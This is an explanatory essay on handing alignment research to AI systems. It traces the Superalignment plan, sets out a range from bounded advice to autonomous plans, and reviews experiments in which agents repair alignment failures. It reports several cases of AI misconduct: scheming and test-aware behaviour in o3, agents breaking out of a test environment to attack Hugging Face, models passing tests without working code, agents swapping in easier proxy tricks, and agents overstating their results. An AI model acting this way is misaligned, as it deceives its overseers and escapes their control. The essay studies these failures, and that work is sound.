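# Relying on AI systems for alignment research: bounded advice and autonomous plans

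## What alignment research is and how AI came to do it

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and alignment research is the work on how to make systems aligned. At the beginning of 2025, researchers at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, still wrote most of the code for this research by hand. A year later the company's AI model, Claude, wrote almost all of it, as Jan Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Claude also ran routine experiments mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading, which means going through records of what a model under study has said and done. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both expect to hand over more of the work to AI as their systems improve, including research meant to keep later, stronger systems safe.

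### Alignment and scheming

Alignment concerns an AI's motives, and Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* separates it from both knowledge and morality. An aligned AI may try to do what its user wants but be too stupid to succeed. An AI that runs a huge phishing campaign for a ruthless scammer is aligned with the scammer. An AI is misaligned if a programmer asks it for a working program and supplies tests, and it finds a way to pass the tests without making the program work. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, often did this sort of thing.

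The phishing example suggests that developers want more than an AI that does as it is told. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes "goal alignment" from "value alignment". Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is the ability to hold to a set of principles and act reasonably on them when instructions are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. The scammer's assistant has goal alignment but lacks value alignment. Pachocki is referring to value alignment when he discusses the long-term importance of the research. He regards generalisation as the basic difficulty of value alignment, because a model learns its values in training and then meets situations that training did not contain.

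An incident from the summer of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Pachocki writes that the agents kept to one boundary throughout, which was not trying to manipulate people. They still took actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

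Scheming is a narrower and more worrying failure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute use the term for an AI that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers it up. To an outsider, a trader who does this well looks as law-abiding as an honest colleague, and more successful. In alignment research, a scheming AI might find a fault in its successor and leave it out of the report because the fault serves the AI's hidden objective. Simpler deceptions are far more common. For instance, a model can say that it has finished a task when it has not, without having any hidden plan.

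Developers usually deal with a fault by training the model until the unwanted behaviour disappears. With scheming, this is poor evidence of a cure, because the model may only have learned to hide it. OpenAI encountered this problem in experiments with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained a version of the model o3 to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. In more than 180 new test environments, the rate at which it deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made models more likely to notice that they were being tested, and when the researchers edited that awareness out of a model's written reasoning, scheming increased. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they noticed the test. In conversations that resembled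 ordinary use, where OpenAI measured deception by a different method, the training reduced it only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

Anyone who plans to use AI systems as alignment researchers also faces this difficulty, because a scheming AI could sabotage the research meant to expose it.

### Three kinds of alignment work

Alignment research covers jobs that differ widely in how easily an AI could take them over. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three.

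**Empirical research** means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what the researchers are aiming for. A typical task is finding which of several training methods most improves a model's score on a test of honesty. Cotton-Barratt considers this the most obvious fit for the AI systems now arriving. The skills it needs overlap heavily with those for making AI more capable, so developers will automate it even if no one makes a special effort to do so for alignment.

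**Conceptual research** is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. For example, it includes deciding what a test of honesty should count as a lie, and whether a high score would be evidence about a much more capable model. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests and metrics as conceptual research, although in current practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. Conceptual work is harder to automate because there are few ways to verify progress.

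**Direct work** makes a particular system more aligned. An AI might audit the training data of a model under development for material that would reward cheating, or monitor the model while it trains. Cotton-Barratt says direct work differs from empirical research much as engineering differs from science. In the most extreme case, an AI takes part in its own training, reflecting on each change and accepting those that make it more aligned. This could draw on the AI's full reasoning ability, but it would depend on the AI being sufficiently aligned at the start, and people may struggle to be confident of that.

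Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the categories blur, and a single project can involve all of them. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude searched for training methods to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This search was empirical research. Anthropic also had one Claude model try to correct an early version of a stronger one, which is direct work. People had already done most of the conceptual work when they built the public tests and decided which failures to target.

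That division of labour may last for a while. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, similarly distinguishes research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from conceptual research. He hopes that having AI do a great deal of the first kind will help people automate conceptual research safely. Cotton-Barratt argues that if AI can run experiments in bulk before it can think well about what they should measure, specifying the right measurements becomes more urgent.

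### The 2022 proposal and the Superalignment team

The idea of handing alignment research to AI came before the systems that can do it. On 29 March 2022 Leike, who then worked on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" on his personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The phrase comes from business, where a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is still useful. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike described it more loosely as a "sufficiently aligned" system that speeds up the research needed to align more capable ones.

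Leike started from the possibility that people cannot find a complete solution to alignment unaided, but might still be able to build a research assistant that could. The assistant would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because a machine can work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike also held that judging an idea is often easier than having one. A person may well recognise the best of a million proposals even if they could never have thought of it. The field also had more good projects than people to carry them out, so automation would let organisations make more progress by spending money on computing power.

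The standard of safety was modest too. An AI can help with alignment research without access to the open internet, and it does not have to reveal everything it knows so long as some of what it says is useful. The main drawback Leike named was that a system good at alignment research is probably close in design to one that speeds up AI development in general, which could then advance faster than alignment research. He replied that machine learning research looked very likely to be automated anyway.

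OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and then chief scientist, to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. Existing methods relied on human supervision, but people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably. The team therefore set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. To align that first researcher, the team would use AI to help people judge work that was hard to evaluate, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. To test the whole procedure, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.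 OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Critics responded within the month. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment of resources but doubted the plan. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher, so the first step already required people to align a powerful general system. He also compared a chain of AIs, each aligning the next, to a game of telephone in which flaws carry over and accumulate. OpenAI intended to guard against this by keeping the steps small and measuring progress along the way. Leike suggested at the time that the alignment of GPT-5, then a future model, would be one indicator. Mowshowitz objected that success with such a model might be weak evidence about a superintelligent one.

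In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company disbanded the team before it could settle the matter, moving its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team. They agreed that its allocation had never come close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

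The team had published some research by then, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had not built its automated researcher. The team's end is better evidence of how a company treats a costly safety promise under commercial pressure than of whether the plan could have worked.

### What developers intend now

The plan continued after the team ended. Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that instead of aligning superintelligence directly, researchers need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike thought such a model was in sight but described aligning superintelligence as unsolved. In August Anthropic went a little further, writing that once Claude is better at this research than the best people, "we might want Claude to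 directly align its stronger successors".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". According to Kahn, the researcher would differ from the intern in being able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This is a larger change than the job titles suggest, because people have so far chosen the research questions themselves.

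OpenAI's own figures show that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human research staff. However, very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. In November the company reported that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and it still described humans as central to AI development (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

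Both companies give speed as a main reason for automating the work, since they fear that human safety research will fall behind AI that helps build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to an aligned version of this process. Pachocki wants people to remain part of it and hopes that companies will slow down until they share safety standards.

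Bowkis and colleagues call automating alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, and they sketch how it might work. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming. They then use the agents to assemble a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for each new generation, and automate more of the research each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand them primary responsibility for the research.

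Developers have begun the early part of this sequence, but nobody has agreed where it should stop. How much of the work may people hand over, given what they can still check? If a company releases a system based on a safety case that AI systems wrote, who is accountable for the result to the people affected?

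## The range from bounded advice to autonomous plans

A developer delegates very little when it asks an AI to list the flaws in an experiment, but almost everything when it asks how to make its next model safe and then does whatever the AI recommends. The field has no established terms for the two ends of this range, so the labels here are descriptive. **Bounded advice** is AI output that answers a question people set, within a stated scope, and that people check before deciding whether to use it. An **autonomous alignment plan** is a programme for making AI safe in which an AI chooses the problems, the methods and the standard of success, and others, whether people or further AI systems, act on its conclusions without independent human judgement.

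Many real arrangements meet only part of either definition. Five questions help to place them:

- Who sets the problem?
- Who chooses the method?
- Who judges the result? One party may write the standard and another apply it.
- Who acts on the result?
- Can people still refuse or reverse it? Refusal comes before the action and reversal after it. A team can decline a proposed experiment, but a company that has published a model cannot call back the copies.

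In bounded advice, people set the problem, judge the answer and keep the power to refuse it, though the AI may choose the method. In an autonomous plan, the AI sets the problem, chooses the method and judges the answer. People may still be able to refuse the answer, but they have no judgement of their own to base a refusal on.

Writing a plan and carrying it out are different steps, and an AI can do either autonomously. Suppose an AI drafts a laboratory's research agenda for the year, including which failures to study and what would count as success. If human researchers carry out every step because they see no reason to object, the AI has still planned autonomously. If researchers instead write the agenda and agents run the experiments overnight with nobody watching, the agents are carrying out the researchers' plan autonomously. An AI can also do both, for example by deciding that its successor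 needs a different training method and then starting the training.

### How existing distinctions fit

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo describe three ways of deploying a capable AI. A tool performs set functions through an interface built for them, as a search engine does. A fully autonomous AI pursues goals that it acquired in training, and people may have no veto. A supervised delegate falls between the two. It makes and carries out decisions on request but has no goals beyond the request. It would not take an unrequested action even if doing so would benefit the user, and it would not stop the user from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo consider this limit an advantage because a clear boundary could prevent a gradual shift to full autonomy.

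The stated scope of bounded advice has the same purpose. But a delegate acts as well as advises, so people may see a result only after it has taken effect. Tallinn and Ngo argue that delegates will remain trustworthy only if people continuously monitor and evaluate them.

An AI's research ability is separate from its independence. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP, the expert-level AI researcher of the 2022 proposal, from **hand-off**, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. An AI might do excellent research that is safe to use only because people supervise it, and Carlsmith thinks this could remain true even of significantly superhuman researchers. Supervision need not delay the work. AI systems could run the whole process while people evaluated the output as it appeared and intervened only if they found a problem,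 though they would have to find it in time. The AI might then set problems, choose methods and act, while people still judged the results and could stop the work.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses **deference** to mean relying on an AI's judgement without being able to check it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, full deference means that people trust the AI with everything and have no safeguards that would contain it if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Both the trust and the lack of safeguards come in degrees. Under partial deference, people might rely on an AI in some areas that are hard to check and do the work themselves in others, with safeguards that would catch only some kinds of misbehaviour. They might also defer completely on a few tasks and not at all on the rest, which Greenblatt expects to be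 important well before full deference.

Even under full deference, as Greenblatt would like it to go, people would keep formal authority. The AIs would follow orders from some group of people, be honest with that group and let it change the rules they work under. People would also keep long-run decisions, such as how to govern the Earth. Without other safeguards, however, this authority lasts only as long as the AIs respect it, so whether people can refuse a result depends on whether they could enforce the refusal.

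The research group Epoch AI measures how much of a task the AI does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in AI research and grades each from 0 to 5:

| Grade | What the AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Meaningful help with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
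| 3 | Large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the grading is quite subjective. The scale also combines who does a task with who judges it, since the step from 4 to 5 removes human approval, and it leaves out whether anyone could reverse the outcome. Because it grades each task separately, the same grade can mean very different things. If AI earned a 5 for monitoring training runs, people could still be in charge of the research. A 5 for deciding which experiments to run would give AI much more control over it. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* draws this distinction between "pipeline automation", in which AI runs a process that people designed, and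 "research automation", which includes coming up with the ideas.

Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton pay most attention to how people judge the result. Their *Automation collapse* (2024) concerns the development of a safety algorithm, meaning a procedure that takes in data and produces a safe, highly capable AI. It sets out four levels:

1. People write the algorithm, and AI fills in details that people are confident cannot compromise its safety.
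2. AI writes the algorithm, and people check it by looking at experimental results from the systems it trains.
3. AI writes the algorithm, and people check the algorithm itself and the reasoning behind it as well as the results.
4. People trust the AI to know when it is right, so they do not need to check.

Transformer places the uses it surveyed at level 1, including AI systems that monitor other models' written reasoning and look for attempted misuse. Irving, Korbak and Hilton set level 4 aside because it requires more capable AI than automated alignment plans usually start with.

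Their main argument is that level 2 reduces to level 1. Suppose an AI invents a training method, and a model trained with it passes every test. People still need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed. They could study what the AI did until they understood why the method should work, but that would be level 3. Otherwise they need a good reason to trust the whole arrangement of AI researcher, working environment and tests. If they have one, they have in effect designed a safety algorithm themselves and left the details to AI, which is level 1.

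Irving, Korbak and Hilton do not see this as a defect, since the arrangement might still speed up research a great deal. They want people to scrutinize it as they would any human design, and to try to write its safety case before starting. People who let an AI choose the method still have to show that their tests would catch a bad method they had not foreseen.

### Six tasks on the range

The same task can fall in different places depending on how people organise it, so each row below assumes a particular arrangement.

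| Task | Who sets the problem | Who chooses the method | Who judges the result | Who acts on it | Can people refuse or reverse it? | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment that researchers designed | People | AI, within the design | People, by reading and testing the code | People | Yes, easily | Bounded advice |
| Summarising a literature for a team that is choosing a project | People | AI | People, if they look at the sources | People | Yes, if they notice what is missing | Bounded advice, with some deference about what to leave out |
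| Raising a score on a fixed safety benchmark without supervision | People | AI | An automatic test that people chose, then people | People, if they adopt the method | Yes, before they adopt it | Bounded advice, with autonomous execution |
| Proposing a research agenda for people to debate | AI | AI | People, largely by argument | People | Yes, at each new project | An AI-written plan under human judgement |
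| Writing the safety assessment of a successor for managers to approve | People | AI | People, if they can check the reasoning | People | Yes before release, with difficulty afterwards | Bounded advice if people can check it, otherwise deference |
| Training that successor by a plan of the AI's own | AI | AI | AI | AI | Only if people can stop the training | Autonomous plan |

People act on the result in every row except the last, so the cases differ mostly in who sets the problem and who can judge the answer.

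An AI-written literature summary can influence the research agenda even when nobody asked the AI to propose one, because it may leave out a paper that would have changed the choice of project. Checking every sentence against its source will not reveal the omission, but a researcher who knows the field can search for missing papers with little effort.

The last row partly resembles an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, proposed fixes for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But people chose the failures to fix and compared the result with the released version of Opus 4.8. In those respects, the experiment is closer to the benchmark task than to a successor trained by an AI's own plan.

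### An agent that works alone on a question people set

Unsupervised work on a fixed benchmark is hard to place on this range because the agent works independently but on a limited task. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and built on one another's results. In the main runs, nobody told them which idea to pursue. This part of the work would probably earn a 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

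The work was still bounded because people had made many of the decisions beforehand. They chose the failures and the tests. They also prohibited any use of test data, and any training data copied from the agents or other leading models. The rules disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability, whatever its safety score. The researchers hid one further safety test from the agents to find out whether an improvement carried over.

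The scoring formula also contained a human judgement. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9 on a test with a maximum of 1, the method has closed 0.3 of a gap of 0.4, or 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 75% of the gap on two tests and does nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is zero. People had therefore decided in advance that a method must help on every test to score above zero.

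A separate evaluator ran the tests, and a monitor read the code and could reject it. No person judged each method as it came in. The monitor was built on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so some of the checking already relied on AI. But the agents could not change the standard used to judge their methods. In the terms of *Automation collapse*, the experiment was mostly at level 2, so its value as evidence of safety depends on whether the tests would expose a method that only seemed to work. The hidden test was one safeguard against such methods.

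An agent given a fixed question can also drift away from it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stood in for people who must supervise an AI more capable than themselves. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it had the strong model choose that answer and skipped the teacher. When the task was to predict whether a piece of code was correct, an agent found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer.

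Neither trick would help anyone supervise a stronger AI. The agents had replaced the researchers' question with an easier one that was scored the same way. Tallinn and Ngo want a delegate to interpret its task according to what people evidently mean, and by that standard both tricks were outside the task's scope. The researchers were able to find and disqualify these entries because they looked at the methods as well as the scores.

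This kind of work could move towards an autonomous plan without any change in the agents' ability if the agents began to write the tests as well, or if a company put the winning methods straight into its products. The number of methods agents produce could have the same effect less obviously. Chen and colleagues report that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. They therefore required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training, so that people could follow what it had tried. They froze the text before anyone saw a result, so that the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. They favour having people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

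That division works only while people can understand the findings. Anthropic thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them. Its researchers could still interpret what the agents had done and why, but they warn that the ideas might become much harder to verify, producing an "alien science". People could then set the question as carefully as before and still be unable to judge the answer.

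### Advice that nobody can evaluate

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model. It asks its current AI for an **overall safety assessment**, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming. The AI returns several hundred pages and an estimate of 98%. The managers read the summary, ask the AI some questions, find no fault in its answers and approve the release, as they have after every previous assessment. Formally this is advice, because people set the question, received an answer within its scope and made the decision.

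Some research tasks are crisp, with clear criteria for success, such as raising a benchmark score. Others are fuzzy, and experts may disagree about the result. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge it, so that their approval does not show that the answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues count compiling an overall safety assessment among these hard-to-supervise tasks. They argue that research agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading assessments even if the agents were not scheming.

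If the managers would have approved a wrong assessment as readily as a right one, the AI's judgement decided the release. To find out whether this happened, one could ask what finding would have led the managers to refuse, and whether they could have recognised it. The answer will often be a matter of degree. Managers might catch a misreported test score but miss an unsound inference from a hundred accurate scores, in which case they checked the data but relied on the AI for the conclusion.

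Following one such assessment means deferring to the AI on a single task. The advice becomes, in effect, an autonomous plan when the AI recommends which risks to study, how to study them and what evidence is sufficient throughout a programme, and people adopt each recommendation because they have no basis for choosing another. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research considers an arrangement in which people keep the ultimate strategic decisions and take advice from AI. Greenblatt writes that it is unclear whether this notably lowers how aligned the AI must be or how good its judgement must be. The doubt is reasonable, because bad advice does as much harm as a bad decision if everyone follows it.

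People may follow such advice even when they feel uneasy about it. Tallinn and Ngo point out that once AIs make better strategic decisions than people, an AI that doesn't have to wait for human decisions will be faster than its more closely supervised competitors. A manager who wants to delay a release has to give a reason, and a manager who can't evaluate the assessment can offer only a general worry against a definite commercial loss.

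Companies also have a motive to keep calling the arrangement advice. Greenblatt expects that they may want to deny deferring to AI, because full deference sounds frightening, and that denying it would let them avoid admitting how well aligned their systems need to be.

One could fairly object that this kind of reliance is not unusual, since patients take medicines they cannot evaluate and nobody describes them as following an autonomous plan. Carlsmith's distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it helps describe what patients do. A patient who cannot judge a prescription can still know something about the doctor's training and record, and can ask for a second opinion. People might come to have similar evidence about an AI, and deferring to it could then be wise. It would still be deference, because the evidence would concern the AI's general reliability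 and nobody would have checked the particular answer.

There is little evidence of that kind for alignment research. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they used no benchmark, behavioural test or standard checklist to decide whether an AI was ready to take on the work. They knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what "good enough" would mean.

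## What AI systems have achieved in alignment research so far

AI agents have had their clearest successes in alignment research when people could tell them exactly what to improve. In the August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues found that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce all ten, and that the improvements largely carried over to tests the agents had not worked on. Agents asked to answer an open research question have done much worse.

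### Ten known failures

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers had already studied widely and that a model in public use could plausibly show. Seven were deception, sycophancy, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking and concealing uncertainty. The other three were giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing, and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The researchers defined each failure narrowly. Deception, for example, meant that the model, when pressured, stated something it knew to be false.

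Besides listing the failures and setting the rules against copying, people chose the model to be repaired in each case, a small one with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also chose three to five public benchmarks to score the repair of each failure. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, used harmful requests disguised in three different ways, so that a method could not succeed by blocking only one of them.

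The agents chose which earlier work to build on, what training data to construct, what the training should reward and when to drop an idea. Before each attempt, an agent searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods. Afterwards, it posted its result to a shared leaderboard ranked by score, then started a new session with a file of notes on what it had already tried. In addition to the monitor that read the code, a second monitor checked whether each write-up described the code accurately.

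The agents mainly adapted known methods, quickly and in large numbers. Of the methods they proposed against sycophancy, 98% extended a published technique by training the model on answers of its own that did not give in to the user. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel. The benchmark scores were as good or better, but in a separate audit the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

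The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures on the benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The researchers then picked one leading method per failure and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gain persisted. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The Petri results are cleaner evidence because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to pick the method.

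The choice of benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When agents worked on only one benchmark for a failure, the result did not generalise. The people who assembled several different tests of the same failure therefore deserve part of the credit for the successful runs.

Even a good result on these tests is indirect evidence about how a model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through. They checked for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities undetected. An agent that works by raising a benchmark score also cannot work on failures that have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

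### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and write the idea up, but the idea itself had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The research team implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

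On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the training, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

The comparison favoured the agents in two ways, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. First, the human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. Revision matters because a method gets zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Second, the agents' figure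 was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is.

Another comparison is more informative about what people add. In 30 runs, the researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from, which they had to try faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on this kind of problem. However, all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment shows only that it made little difference who picked the first idea, not that agents could have managed without the ideas people had already published.

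### Weaker models and stronger ones

The main experiment used a strong AI to repair weak models, whereas developers hope to use today's models to repair their successors. Chen and colleagues tried a form of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not propose new training methods, and it had to address all ten failures together because fixing one can make another worse. The researchers rejected any solution that made Opus 4.8 refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware of being tested.

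In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and raised the early Opus 4.8's alignment score in the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for so little data, although the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The successor was also barely stronger than the model correcting it, scoring 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability to Sonnet 5's 156. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about correcting a far more capable successor.

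The earlier Anthropic study, by Wen and colleagues, dealt with that larger gap through a simulation. A weak model labels examples, such as marking which of two answers is better, and a strong model learns from the labels even though some are wrong. The hope is that the strong model will pick up what the teacher was trying to convey and do better than the teacher itself. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

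performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, or 0.75 of the gap. A value of 0 would mean that it did no better than the weak model, and a value of 1 would mean that it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

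The agents tried to raise this number. In its survey of earlier experiments, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents improved on a "bounded" human comparison, meaning one in which the human effort had limits.

Calculating the score requires the correct answers, both to find the upper limit and to mark the result. Wen and colleagues used tasks whose answers people already knew. People supervising an AI more capable than themselves would often lack such answers, and the agents would then have no score to raise. Agents can also raise the score by getting round the weak teacher instead of finding a better way to learn from it, so their shortcuts on mathematics and code could look like progress until people examined the methods.

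### Research questions without a ready-made score

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, wanted to know how well agents would do research without a score to raise. They found two teams whose research papers were finished but not yet public, so an agent could not look up the results. They gave each team's central question to an agent and asked members of the team, who had spent months on that question, to review the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

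One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model built for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, additional credit for experiments, and web access.

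The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance, the personas paper received 2 and the Toronto paper received 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the Toronto paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

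The agents failed despite having the technical skill they needed. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nearly all of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected this work to go wrong. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, which might interest alignment researchers.

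The agents' problems began when their first hypotheses failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The Toronto agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments, then spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result. Both agents could consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

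When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the Toronto task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems recurred. GPT-5.6 Sol found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the results. They have published the logs and the reviews of both papers so that others can check their work. The agents had only six days, while the human teams had months, but the agents did not spend their full budgets, which suggests that more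 time alone would not have fixed the papers.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what Anthropic's technology can do.

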